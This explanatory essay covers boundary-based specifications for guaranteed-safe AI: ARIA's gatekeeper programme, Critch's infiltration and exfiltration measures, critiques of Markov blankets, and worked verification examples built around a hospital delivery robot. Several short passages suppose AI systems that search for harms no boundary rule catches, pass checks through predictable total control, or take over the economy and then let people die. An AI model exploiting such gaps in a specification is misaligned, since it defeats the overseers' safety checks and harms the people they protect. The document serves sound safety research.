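# Representing stakeholder boundaries in formal world models for guaranteed-safe AI

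## The proposal and the world models it relies on

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers prove, against a mathematical model of the world, that an AI system will keep within a written specification. Unlike tests, which sample what a system does, a proof covers every case that the model allows. But it covers only the specified property, so safety depends heavily on the specification. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes online as "davidad", proposed building the specification around boundaries, so that the system must not violate the boundary of a person or a group. A boundary here is whatever separates the inside of that person or group from the rest of the world and carries influence in and out, such as a person's skin. The people, groups and other entities that such a specification protects are its stakeholders.

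A rule against violating people's boundaries is attractive because it is short. If leaving those boundaries intact is enough to keep people safe, nobody has to write down everything they value. But a machine has to check the rule, and "do not violate a boundary" does not yet have a formal definition that a machine could use.

### Model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the possible states of the world and how they change, including in response to the AI system's actions. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not bring about. The verifier takes the system, the model and the specification and returns a quantitative guarantee. Ideally this is a proof; failing that, it is a bound on the probability of the system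 violating the specification, or at the weakest an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time grows.

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot carries medicines along a hospital corridor that it shares with a patient walking slowly with a drip stand, a nurse in a hurry, and a floor-cleaning robot from another manufacturer. A state of this world records where everyone is, how fast they are moving and whether the ward door is open. A trajectory is one possible sequence of states, such as those on a trip from the pharmacy hatch to the ward. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a state or a trajectory, such as "the delivery robot has struck the patient". A specification could then require that the probability of striking the patient on any one trip stay below one in a million.

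The formal version runs as follows. A policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do, maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

where S is the set of states, A the actions and O the observations. Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of". Given a state and an action, then, the model returns a set of probability distributions over what the system will observe and what state comes next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or brackets that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the answer lies in a permissible range. (Dalrymple and colleagues would like collective deliberation to set the criteria.)

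Without a world model, a specification can only relate the system's outputs to its inputs. It can cap the current that the robot sends to its motors, but it cannot cover injury, which happens afterwards in the corridor and depends on where the patient is standing.

Every guarantee, however, holds only relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps and about 37% after 1,000, which a robot making ten decisions a second reaches in under two minutes. Their remedies are models that err on the side of allowing too much, monitors that compare incoming observations with the model during operation, and a backup controller that takes over when the two don't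 match.

The paper also ranks specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 6 is also hand-written, but it is comprehensive and takes substantial effort. Using boundaries is in effect an attempt to get roughly the coverage of level 6 with roughly the effort of level 3. The paper's example of a household robot shows how far off that is, since the robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but does not give a formula for it. The paper warns that a proxy for harm can track harm well in ordinary life but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. A boundary predicate would be such a proxy, and a good planner could search for harms that cross no boundary.

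### The gatekeeper and what its models must allow

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, turned the design into a funding programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI system operate only within limits supported by a proof. It has three AI components, each adapted from a leading general-purpose model. The first helps human experts write the world model and the specifications. The second searches for proofs and produces certificates, a form of evidence that can be checked by a simple, trusted program. The third is trained to become the controller that will do the work, in a form the prover can handle.

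Because a checker verifies each proof, people don't need to trust the large model that produces it. They do need to trust the world model and the specification. If either is wrong, the checker will still accept a valid proof, but that proof won't establish that the real system is safe. Dalrymple therefore requires teams of humans to audit the models in a language they can read. One stated aim of the programme was to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.

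Dalrymple wanted the language to have as few built-in assumptions as possible. The state space can be infinite, continuous or even infinite-dimensional. The only restriction is that it be σ-compact, meaning that it is a countable union of compact pieces. The real line qualifies because it is the union of the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on. The corridor already needs a mixture of continuous and discrete states, because positions and speeds vary continuously while the ward door is either open or shut. The existing languages he wanted to unify include differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places, common in models of concurrent systems) and even large language models, which he treats as a kind of probabilistic program.

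The models must also represent two kinds of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes with probabilities. For example, engineers can measure how often the robot's wheels slip on a wet floor. Knightian uncertainty is a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached, and the patient's next move is a plausible example. Dalrymple argues for keeping the two separate because some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, not even a natural notion of "uniform". This is why the formula above uses a set of distributions. The model lists the ways the patient might behave, each of which may involve chance. Because the verifier has to establish safety for every one of them, nobody needs an accurate theory of the patient's mind.

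Someone has to choose the size of the set. If it includes a patient who may lunge at the robot at any speed from any distance, hardly any controller passes and the medicines aren't delivered. If it includes only patients who walk in straight lines, the proof is easy but doesn't cover the man who stops to adjust his drip. A commenter on davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the December 2022 forum post from which much of the programme descends, saw much of the plan's difficulty in this choice, because the sets must keep enough probability for workable policies to exist and enough of the worst case to expose a scheming one. The commenter thought that a toy example ought to show whether this works, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

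The most important requirement for boundaries concerns a world model's ontology, the kinds of things and relations it contains. Dalrymple declined to supply an ontology, arguing that the world's complexity is endless and that hand-coded lists of its contents have a poor record in AI. He asked instead for a meta-ontology, a general framework in which people and AI assistants can build whatever ontology a task needs. The theory of ordinary differential equations is a meta-ontology in this sense because it provides variables and rates of change without specifying what the variables represent. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves a boundary rule with nothing to refer to. If the framework doesn't ensure that a model will contain a patient, or skin, someone has to identify the patient in the finished model before any predicate can refer to her.

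### Why boundaries

In the 2022 post, Davidad wanted a system that could help end the period of acute danger from AI without creating catastrophic risks of its own, and he was willing to leave the rest of ethics for later. A partial specification is therefore acceptable if it covers the right part. His Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means relating to duties and prohibitions) is that there is a set of features of finite trajectories, each with a value of zero or below, that humans can understand and that existing science offers a feasible way to keep near zero. Under the hypothesis, if all the features stay near zero, existential safety (roughly, that humanity survives with its future intact) is highly probable.

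He wanted a property weaker than everything humanity would endorse on reflection but stronger than "don't kill everyone". He was optimistic that something natural lies in the wide gap between the two, largely because Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant had made progress on formalising boundaries, Critch in terms of the information that flows through them. A footnote adds that, for an initial period, the score would count only the system's own counterfactual effect on the features, so a mugging that the system had nothing to do with would not count against it.

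In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie report his analogy for the hypothesis. You can know nothing about music and still be confident that your hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The analogy is good, but it relies on a meter for measuring decibels and a body of medical evidence connecting the reading to hearing damage. A boundary feature still needs equivalents of both. Kolly and Segerie add that Dalrymple hoped for safety over a few weeks, until something better came along, and that relying on a partial specification for decades could be risky.

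According to the same post, he proposed to express most of the requirements as violations of Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of something statistically independent. He acknowledged that the system could protect people from violence and pandemics but would probably not get to keep them from dying of cancer, because "cancer takes place inside the Markov Blanket". This implies that the specification does not cover harms that arise inside the blanket, and that a system that went in to cure them would conflict with the specification. If a patient in the corridor collapses from a heart attack, the patient has suffered no boundary violation, but a robot that starts chest compressions may have committed one. The distinction between internal and external harms is also less clear than the remark suggests. Whether a given cancer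 counts as internal depends on how far back the trajectory starts, since tobacco smoke, for example, enters the body from outside long before a tumour grows.

In a forum dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple said his ultimate goal was to formalise three injunctions from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. The first two forbid doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. The third, and most ambitious, forbids excluding humans from cooperation. The delivery robot would harm the patient if it knocked her over. It would disrespect her autonomy if it herded her back to bed because an empty corridor is quicker. And if the two robots used a radio link that the nurse can neither hear nor answer to settle which goes first at every doorway, they would exclude her from an arrangement that governs her workplace.

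Boundaries serve some of these aims better than others. They capture bodily harm well, because a blow has to pass through the skin. Herding the patient does not require touching her, so the boundary would have to enclose her decisions as well as her body. For cooperation, Dalrymple only sketched an approach, which he said he had not thought much about. It would use boundaries to identify the humans in a model, then define a cooperative game in which they count as players, even if the AI system predicts them so well that it would more naturally treat them as part of the environment.

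Dalrymple also agreed in the same dialogue that boundaries would not be sufficient for all of safety, and that clean air and water, for example, would probably need their own specifications. He raised the problem of consent himself. A surgeon's blade passes through the patient's skin, and an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop it. If a crossing is any influence that passes a boundary, and a violation is a crossing that wrongs the one whose boundary it is, then the surgeon's cut is a crossing but not a violation. Dalrymple hoped to distinguish the two using what he called boundary protocols, but he did not see how to fill in their mathematics. He was also dissatisfied with the existing formalism for boundaries, which relied on a single global clock ticking in discrete steps, whereas the programme's models are supposed to handle continuous change.

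In the forum thread *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a critic accepted that boundaries could be formalised but denied that any finite set of rules would ensure existential safety. The most telling case there is an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until humans have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, though nothing has crossed anyone's skin. A defender replied that if the AI had promised support, breaking the promise would be theft and therefore a violation. This reply extends the boundary to include agreements and expectations, so the boundary can no longer be found by looking for a Markov blanket around a body. The reply also does not help if the AI made no promise. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the AI done nothing may not help either if the comparison starts on the day it stops work,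 because the harm comes from doing nothing. The case counts heavily against the hope that boundaries could suffice alone, but does not rule them out as one rule among several.

### Where the programme stands

Both of ARIA's theses list robots in human environments among possible applications, but ARIA has funded other work. In November 2025 it halted the selection of a team for the main machine-learning phase. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and many of the abilities the team would have developed now looked likely to arrive anyway. He chose to widen the mathematical toolkit instead, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

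Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. Under the second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, the £18 million once meant for machine learning goes to tools, and cybersecurity becomes the first area of application. The thesis gives another reason for the change besides the pace of AI: international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight cybersecurity projects totalling £22 million and confirms that a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, which would include a hospital robot, will not go ahead. Ammann still asks for world models with σ-compact state spaces, both kinds of uncertainty and a meta-ontology.

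Neither thesis names the boundaries of agents as a specification. The 2026 thesis uses the word "boundary" for the borders between organisations and the line between hardware and software. The 2024 thesis illustrates a specification with the predicate "Injured" and a limit on the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The 2026 thesis keeps that comparison with inaction. "Injured" describes a person's condition, whereas a boundary rule concerns how an influence reached that person. The patient with the heart attack satisfies "Injured" even though no boundary rule was breached. The delivery robot may breach a boundary rule without injuring her if it reads her medical chart over the hospital's wireless network.

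The omission does not prove that Dalrymple had dropped boundaries, since the dialogue in which he lists his three aims already refers to the ARIA programme and its thesis. Boundaries may have been of little use in a funding document that focused first on power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. But the omission means that the proposal relies on forum writing, and that no official text gives a worked-out definition. Dalrymple pointed to Critch for the mathematics.

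## Boundaries defined by the flow of information

The mathematics that Dalrymple had in mind comes from a forum post, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022), which starts from cell membranes, fences and national borders and uses them to define a living system. A living system is a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence inward and others carry it outward. The boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep the system going.

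The definition uses only probability and causation and does not refer to the system's preferences, which is much of its appeal for Critch. People with very different values can still agree on whether information passed from one place to another, so he conjectures that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm even among parties who agree on little else. He labels this as speculation, though he thinks it could be made into a theorem. Most objections dispute that the definition is so independent of anyone's point of view.

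### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. He then splits the state into four variables:

- V, the interior, which he calls the viscera
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls (roughly, perceptions)
- A, the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls (roughly, actions)
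- E, the environment

For the patient in the hospital corridor, V would include her organs and brain activity, P her retinas and eardrums, A her voice and hand movements, and E the robots, the nurse and the door. Everything in the world must belong to exactly one of the four, but they don't have to be separate regions of space.

From one time step to the next, V and A may depend on the previous V, A and P, while P and E may depend on the previous A, P and E. The four arrows from E to the next V and A, and from V to the next P and E, should therefore be nearly absent. For example, light reaches the patient's brain through her eyes, and her wish for water reaches the nurse through her voice.

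Real bodies leak. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language version of Critch's post, gives the examples of viruses in the air, which get in, and brain waves, which get out. Critch therefore measures how close the four arrows are to being absent. His tool is conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), the number of bits that Y adds to what someone who already knows Z can tell about X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. With a prime marking the next time step, the two measures are:

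Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E)

Agg combines the values from all time steps into one number. Critch leaves open whether it is an average, a discounted average or a maximum, and the choice matters a lot for a safety rule. If one bit leaks in a single step of a thousand-step delivery, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit.

The part about decisions uses a decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. Because the rule ignores E, it can describe the patient perfectly only if the corridor affects her solely through her senses. Critch scores a rule by how inaccurately it describes what the system does. One of his suggested scores is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. By a standard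 identity, infiltration in a single step equals this divergence for the best possible rule. Infiltration therefore also measures how inaccurate it is, at best, to describe the patient as deciding for herself.

In Critch's sense, the system survives over a period if one decision rule describes it well throughout. Infiltration has to stay low, and the system's own choices must not ruin the rule that produces them. The decisions can be poor, so a patient who refuses her medicine for bad reasons has as much of a boundary as one who takes it.

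### A leaky coin

A toy case shows how the infiltration measure behaves. Let E be a fair coin, tossed again at every step and independent of everything else, and let V be a single bit. The next V copies E with probability L and is otherwise set by a separate fair coin toss. A and P have no effect.

The next V then matches E with probability (1 + L)/2. Without knowledge of E, V′ carries one full bit of uncertainty. Knowledge of E reduces this to H((1 + L)/2), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The difference is the infiltration:

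Infiltration = 1 − H((1 + L)/2)

This is about 0.007 bits for L = 0.1, 0.19 bits for L = 0.5, and 1 bit for L = 1. For small L it is close to 0.72 L², so making a leak ten times rarer makes the value a hundred times smaller.

In this example, even a limit of 0.007 bits per step lets the environment set the interior directly in one step out of ten. To reduce that to one step in a million, the limit would have to be around 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits per step. The number of bits also doesn't measure severity, since one bit may determine whether the patient's toe twitches or whether her heart stops.

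A reading also depends on which features of the boundary are classed as active and which as passive. Suppose the delivery robot pushes the patient's arm aside. If the position of her arm belongs to A, the push is an influence of E on A′ and counts as infiltration, but if it belongs to P, the push counts only as ordinary perception. In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Scott Garrabrant objected that some parts of a boundary seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither. Critch replied that one could assign each fine-grained feature by its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, here the interior and the environment. Garrabrant accepted that a definition could force such a split but found it "a little too approximate to my taste". The patient's arm illustrates his objection, because she moves it most of the time but the robot moves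 it during the push.

Lakin goes further than Critch and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. This definition excludes any harm that arrives through the passive boundary P, such as a lie. Critch accepts that a crossing is not a violation if it respects the system's own decision rule.

### Agents that move

In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an objection that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket in the textbook sense is a set of nodes in a graph of variables. Suppose the graph has a node for each small region of the corridor at each moment. If the patient stood still, or walked in a straight line at a known speed, one could mark the nodes that surround her. But she steps left or right, away from the side where she hears the robot, so no fixed set of nodes encloses all of her, and only her, in both cases.

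Observing which way the patient goes does not help, because a blanket is a property of the probabilities before the outcome is known. Once every value is known, all variables are trivially independent of each other. A graph could instead include a node for "the patient, wherever she is", but drawing it requires having already identified the patient, which is what the blanket was meant to do.

A boundary fixed in place would raise false alarms in a safety specification. The forum post *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* considers an interior that has spread past the boundary drawn around it. The part outside exchanges information with its surroundings without going through that boundary, so infiltration and exfiltration are both above zero. By the same reasoning, both would be above zero for a patient who walks out of the region a modeller marked as hers, even though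 nobody has done anything to her.

John Wentworth, who has also worked on Markov blankets, replied that the objection applies only to a narrow version of the idea. Under the general definition, a blanket need not be a set of nodes. It can be any random variable, as long as the inside and the outside are independent given its value. The temperature of the patient's skin is such a variable, although it is a complicated function of the corridor's physical state because the skin keeps moving. In the discussion under Lakin's post, Wentworth calls such blankets workable for "things which move", but admits that he does not have a full answer.

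Demski partly retracted his objection, adding a note that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin removed a summary of the objection from the post. The objection never applied strongly to Critch's definition, because his V, A, P and E are functions of the whole world state and can follow a moving patient. But somebody still has to supply those functions, and knowing that skin temperature belongs to a blanket is not enough to locate the skin.

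Demski also pointed out that the wider definition loses the arrows of a causal graph, which show what acts on what. Critch needs these arrows to tell input from output, but an arbitrary function of the state has none. The nurse, for example, can warm the patient's skin with a blanket, a lamp or a hot drink. Each has different further effects, so "what happens if the patient's skin gets warmer" has no single answer. Causal abstraction, which relates interventions in a detailed model to interventions in a simpler one, is one possible way to restore the arrows.

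Statistics alone cannot establish causes when part of the system is hidden. *Causal Blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) constructs blankets from "causal states", which group together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions. Rosas and colleagues caution that these states support counterfactual claims only if the whole system is observed. Otherwise, the states show only that one thing helps to predict another. Suppose a bell in the hospital sends the delivery robot on its way and, a moment later, wakes the patient. In a model that omits the bell, the robot's departure predicts her waking, so by the formula the robot has infiltrated her boundary, though it never came near her. Critch avoids this problem by defining his four variables to describe everything in the world, which no world model that engineers can build will do.

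### Which histories count

Both measures depend on a probability distribution over histories of the world, which Critch writes as φ. Mutual information is undefined until someone chooses φ.

Lenia, a simulated world in which smooth patterns glide, grow and decay, shows why φ is awkward to choose. Some of its patterns, called gliders, hold their shape as they travel, so it is natural to think of them as having a boundary. If φ covers only histories in which a lone glider drifts through empty space, so little happens that many ways of dividing up the world score close to zero on both measures, including some that have nothing to do with the glider. If φ also includes histories in which something shoots bullets at the glider or food runs short, these accidental boundaries should drop out, because they don't hold up under disturbance. But then someone has to decide which disturbances to include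 and how often they occur. Under sufficiently contrived starting conditions, everything in Lenia dissolves into noise, and if φ gave those histories much weight, nothing would have a boundary.

In the starker example of the leaky coin, infiltration changes with the coin's bias even though the environment's control over the interior stays the same. When L = 1, the environment completely determines the interior at every step. Infiltration is then 1 bit if the coin is fair, 0.08 bits if it lands heads 99% of the time, and zero if it always lands heads.

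A pump on the drip stand in the corridor could feed a sedative straight into the patient's vein at the same rate in every history that φ includes. An observer would learn nothing new from the rate, so the pump would contribute no infiltration. An erratic pump would score worse than a steady one. An AI system that controlled someone completely and predictably would therefore pass, which is a serious defect in a safety rule.

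Critch's post suggests a repair. By perfect agreement between a decision rule and the true behaviour, he means agreement for every value of E, including values that never occur. The steady pump fails that test because a different rate would have had a different effect. His averaged measures do not enforce this requirement. One could enforce it by setting E by hand and checking whether V′ changes, which is also the principle behind methods that search for agents by intervention. A verifier for guaranteed-safe AI can do this because it has the world model and can put any state into it.

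A related option is to take the highest infiltration over all the distributions of E that the model allows. This maximum is known in information theory as the capacity of the channel from E to V′. The option suits models with Knightian uncertainty, which already supply a set of distributions. For the coin with L = 1, the capacity is 1 bit however the coin lands.

But if "all the distributions" includes every physically possible environment, no patient has much of a boundary, since some environments contain bullets. The modeller must rule some environments out, just as they had to decide how wildly the patient might behave. One proposal is to derive φ from the stable mechanisms of the world being modelled, so that φ accounts for bullets if that world contains a gun. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but two auditors who disagree about what could plausibly happen in a hospital will get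 different readings for the same patient. That weakens Critch's argument that everyone can agree on boundaries.

### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

A similar dispute was already under way in the philosophy of biology. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that living things persist by minimising variational free energy, and its proponents use Markov blankets to mark where an organism ends. Critch found a decomposition nearly identical to his own in a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote. Critch also uses Markov blankets to define boundaries, but he rejects the claim that organisms minimise variational free energy.

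Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this literature mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. They distinguish two ideas that are both called "Markov blankets". A "Pearl blanket", named after Judea Pearl, who introduced the concept, is a tool for reasoning with a graph of variables. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets does not support the idea of Friston blankets, which needs philosophical premises of its own.

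Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles interact at short range and settle into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the interior, and traced the blanket around them. The result looks like a cell with a membrane. In a preprint of their article, Bruineberg and colleagues point out that much of this result came from Friston's own choices. He fixed the number of interior particles in advance and ignored the Newtonian forces that were also part of the simulation. They add that it is no surprise that a cluster's neighbours surround it when forces act only at short range.

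Their other example is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spinal cord fire if a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or if the patient's brain sends a command. In a graph of these events, the Markov blanket of the brain's command includes whatever else causes the same neurons to fire, so it includes the hammer. If the blanket is taken literally as the patient's boundary, the hammer in the doctor's hand is part of that boundary. One could add the tendon and the muscle to the graph, but that would change the blanket, and the graph could always be made more detailed.

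Critch's version avoids the problem with the hammer, which enters the blanket only because the standard construction adds the other causes of any shared effect. Critch instead asks whether E at one step changes V and A at the next, given V, A and P. He can then leave the hammer in E and the stretched tendon in P, and the reflex involves no infiltration.

His formulas also handle a mathematical problem that commentators on the article raised. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* that feedback entangles living things with their surroundings so much that true Markov blankets should be very unusual. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, also see little reason to expect the inside and the outside to be independent given only the present state of the senses and muscles. They argue that, under mild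 assumptions, the two are independent given the whole history of those states.

A blanket made only of present boundary states fails when someone remembers past information, which is why the history matters. If the nurse learned the week's delivery timetable on Monday, her memory still matches the pharmacy's plans on Thursday, although nothing is passing between them and her eyes and hands show no trace of the timetable. Infiltration in Critch's sense can still be zero, because his formula takes V as given, including her memories, and measures only what E adds to a prediction of the next step.

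The objection that the boundary depends on the model still stands. A graph yields a blanket around any node one chooses to call internal, and the mathematics does not determine which node to choose. The article drew 35 commentaries. One replied that a general theory of agents should not be expected to deliver a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to think the boundaries unreal. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) disagreed, arguing that Friston blankets do not do what is claimed for them, even if one accepts them as a construct. *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), the response to the commentaries, closes by criticizing the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

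*Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a number between 0 and 1 at every point in space, which measures how independent inside and outside are, given a local blanket. This describes bodies more realistically, and Critch's measures also vary by degree. But a rule that a machine enforces needs a cut-off, and neither scheme provides one.

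Much of Bruineberg's criticism is compatible with guaranteed-safe AI, because the guarantees hold only relative to a model. If people choose the variables and say which of them make up the patient, they can still use Critch's formulas to measure what bypasses her senses in that model. The criticism does undermine the hope that the formulas would identify her without that help. Dalrymple had not committed to that approach. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he considered building a concept of boundaries into the AI system's general framework, so that people would be more likely to appear among the entities in its models. But he thought that identifying the entities that have boundaries could perhaps just as easily be a layer of interpretation on top.

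### The clock

The global clock that Dalrymple disliked sets the length of the step from V to V′. Critch mentions that this length could become a parameter and doubts that it is crucial, but it can determine the result of these measures.

Suppose that E is a fresh fair coin flip at each tick, that P′ copies E, and that V′ copies P. This models perception, with the world acting on the senses and the senses acting on the mind. Infiltration is zero because P already determines V′. Now let the clock tick half as often, so that "next" means two old steps later. By then the coin's value has passed through P to V, and the earlier P does not reveal it. Infiltration is now 1 bit, although the underlying process has not changed. In the corridor, the patient's view of the robot would count as perception with a tick of a few milliseconds but as infiltration with a tick of several seconds.

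A very short tick avoids this error but gives the verifier many more steps to handle. It does not help with events in different places that have no common rhythm, such as a heartbeat, a radio message between robots and a shift change. Dalrymple preferred to replace the clock with a partial order of causal precedence, in which one event comes before another only if it can influence it, and many pairs of events have no order. He thought that this might be enough for his purposes. Garrabrant wanted to define boundaries without presupposing time. Dalrymple considered that better still and would not have been shocked if it proved necessary, but he expected it to make boundaries even harder to define.

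## Writing a boundary as a predicate and checking it

How hard a boundary rule is to check depends on what the checker must examine. A checker can test a ban on physical contact by examining one trajectory at a time. To test a rule against making people worse off, it must compare the trajectory with a second one in which the AI system did nothing. To test a limit on information flow, such as Critch's, it needs the whole distribution of trajectories.

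### A limit on contact

The simplest boundary rule for the patient in the corridor forbids hard contact. Its predicate, "contact", is true of any state in which the delivery robot presses on her body with more than, say, 50 newtons. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several languages for specifications, among them probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds a deadline and a probability:

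P≤0.03 [ F≤1000 contact ]

Here F≤1000 means "at some point in the next 1,000 steps". The rule limits the chance of contact on a 1,000-step trip to 3%.

Suppose that at each step the patient enters the robot's path with a probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03, and that nobody knows where in that range it lies. Each time she does so, the robot fails to stop with probability 0.001. The chance of contact in a single step, c, is then between 0.00001 and 0.00003, and the chance of at least one contact in n steps is

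1 − (1 − c)^n

For 1,000 steps this gives 1.0% at the low end and just under 3.0% at the high end, so the robot narrowly passes.

The calculation assumes the model is right. If the model may also be wrong with a probability of up to 0.00001 per step, the verifier has to allow for a failure rate of 0.00004 per step. This raises the upper bound to 3.9%, and the robot fails the check.

With a stricter limit, model error becomes the main obstacle. Keeping the risk below one in a million per trip requires the combined probability of contact and model error to stay below about one in a billion per step. Under a standard statistical rule, observing N steps without a discrepancy excludes error rates above 3/N with 95% confidence. At ten steps a second, engineers need about eight hours of observation without a discrepancy to establish an error rate below one in 100,000, and about nine and a half years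 to establish one below one in a billion.

### People as sets of behaviours

The range from 0.01 to 0.03 is Knightian uncertainty, since the model assigns no probabilities to the values in it. The patient may enter the path with probability 0.01 at one step and 0.03 at the next, and the change may depend on anything that has happened so far. The verifier has to establish the bound for every such pattern. In this model the worst pattern is simply 0.03 at every step.

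Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. A set of behaviours, by contrast, only has to include what the real patient does.

The price is caution, as the corridor shows:

| Chance per step that the patient enters the path | Model error per step | Upper bound on contact in 1,000 steps |
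|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.01 | none | 1.0% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | none | 3.0% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | up to 0.00001 | 3.9% |
| anything from 0 to 1 | none | 63% |

If the real patient enters the path with probability 0.01, her risk is 1%, but the verifier can guarantee only that it is at most 3%. A hospital with a limit of 2% would have to reject the robot or reduce its rate of failing to stop from 0.001 to about 0.00067. If the model allows the patient to do anything, the robot has to fail to stop about 33 times less often for the guaranteed bound to return to 3%.

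Verification also becomes more conservative when the model contains several people. A nurse holding the patient's arm will not lunge left while the patient lunges right, but if the model gives each person a separate set of possible behaviours, the verifier must account for that combination. A modeller can rule it out by modelling their behaviour jointly, but this takes more work and adds an assumption that someone has to audit.

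### A certificate for the bound

The formula above works because the chance of contact is the same at every step. In a realistic model, that chance depends on positions, speeds and brake wear, and there is usually no formula for the total probability. One of the certificates that Ammann wants the programme to support is the reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. The "reach" part of the certificate shows that the system gets to its goal. The "avoid" part, which is the only one that matters for contact, shows that the system probably avoids unsafe states on the way.

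To certify the bound, someone has to find a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 once contact has happened.
- The expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, whatever the patient does within her set of behaviours.

The chance of contact is then at most the value of B at the start. If the chance were higher, the expected value of B at the end would exceed its starting value, which contradicts the third condition.

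For the corridor, let B be 1 after contact and 0.00003 × k before it, where k is the number of steps left. If c is the chance of contact in the next step, the expected value of B after that step is at most c + 0.00003 × (k − 1). This is no more than 0.00003 × k when c is at most 0.00003, which holds for every behaviour in the patient's set. At the start k is 1,000, so the chance of contact is at most 3%. Replacing 0.00003 with 0.00004 also covers the model error and raises the bound to 4%.

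As with other certificates, an AI system can search for B, which can even be a neural network, and the checker only has to confirm that B meets the conditions. The third condition is difficult to check in a continuous model because it must hold in infinitely many states. ARIA (2024) proposed dividing such a state space into cases until each remaining proof covers only a compact piece, which this type of certificate can handle.

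### The corridor as a Petri net

In September 2026 the programme's public notebook presented a language for writing models like this one, called *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets* (SDCPNs) (ARIA, 2026). Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which happen too rarely to study by observation.

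In a plain Petri net, transitions move tokens between places. An SDCPN adds four features:

- Tokens carry data, known as their colour. A transition can have a guard, a function G(x) of these data that must equal 1 before the transition can fire.
- Transitions fire after random delays, and the rate can depend on the data.
- The data can change continuously according to differential equations.
- These equations can include random noise.

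In the corridor example, a token represents the patient and carries her position and speed. Her token starts in the place "By the wall", and the transition "Step out" moves it to "In the path". The robot's token carries its position, speed and brake wear, and differential equations update both positions. The transition "Strike" has a guard that equals 1 only if the robot and the patient are touching with a force above 50 newtons. When "Strike" fires, it puts a token in the place "Contact". The boundary predicate is "Contact holds at least one token".

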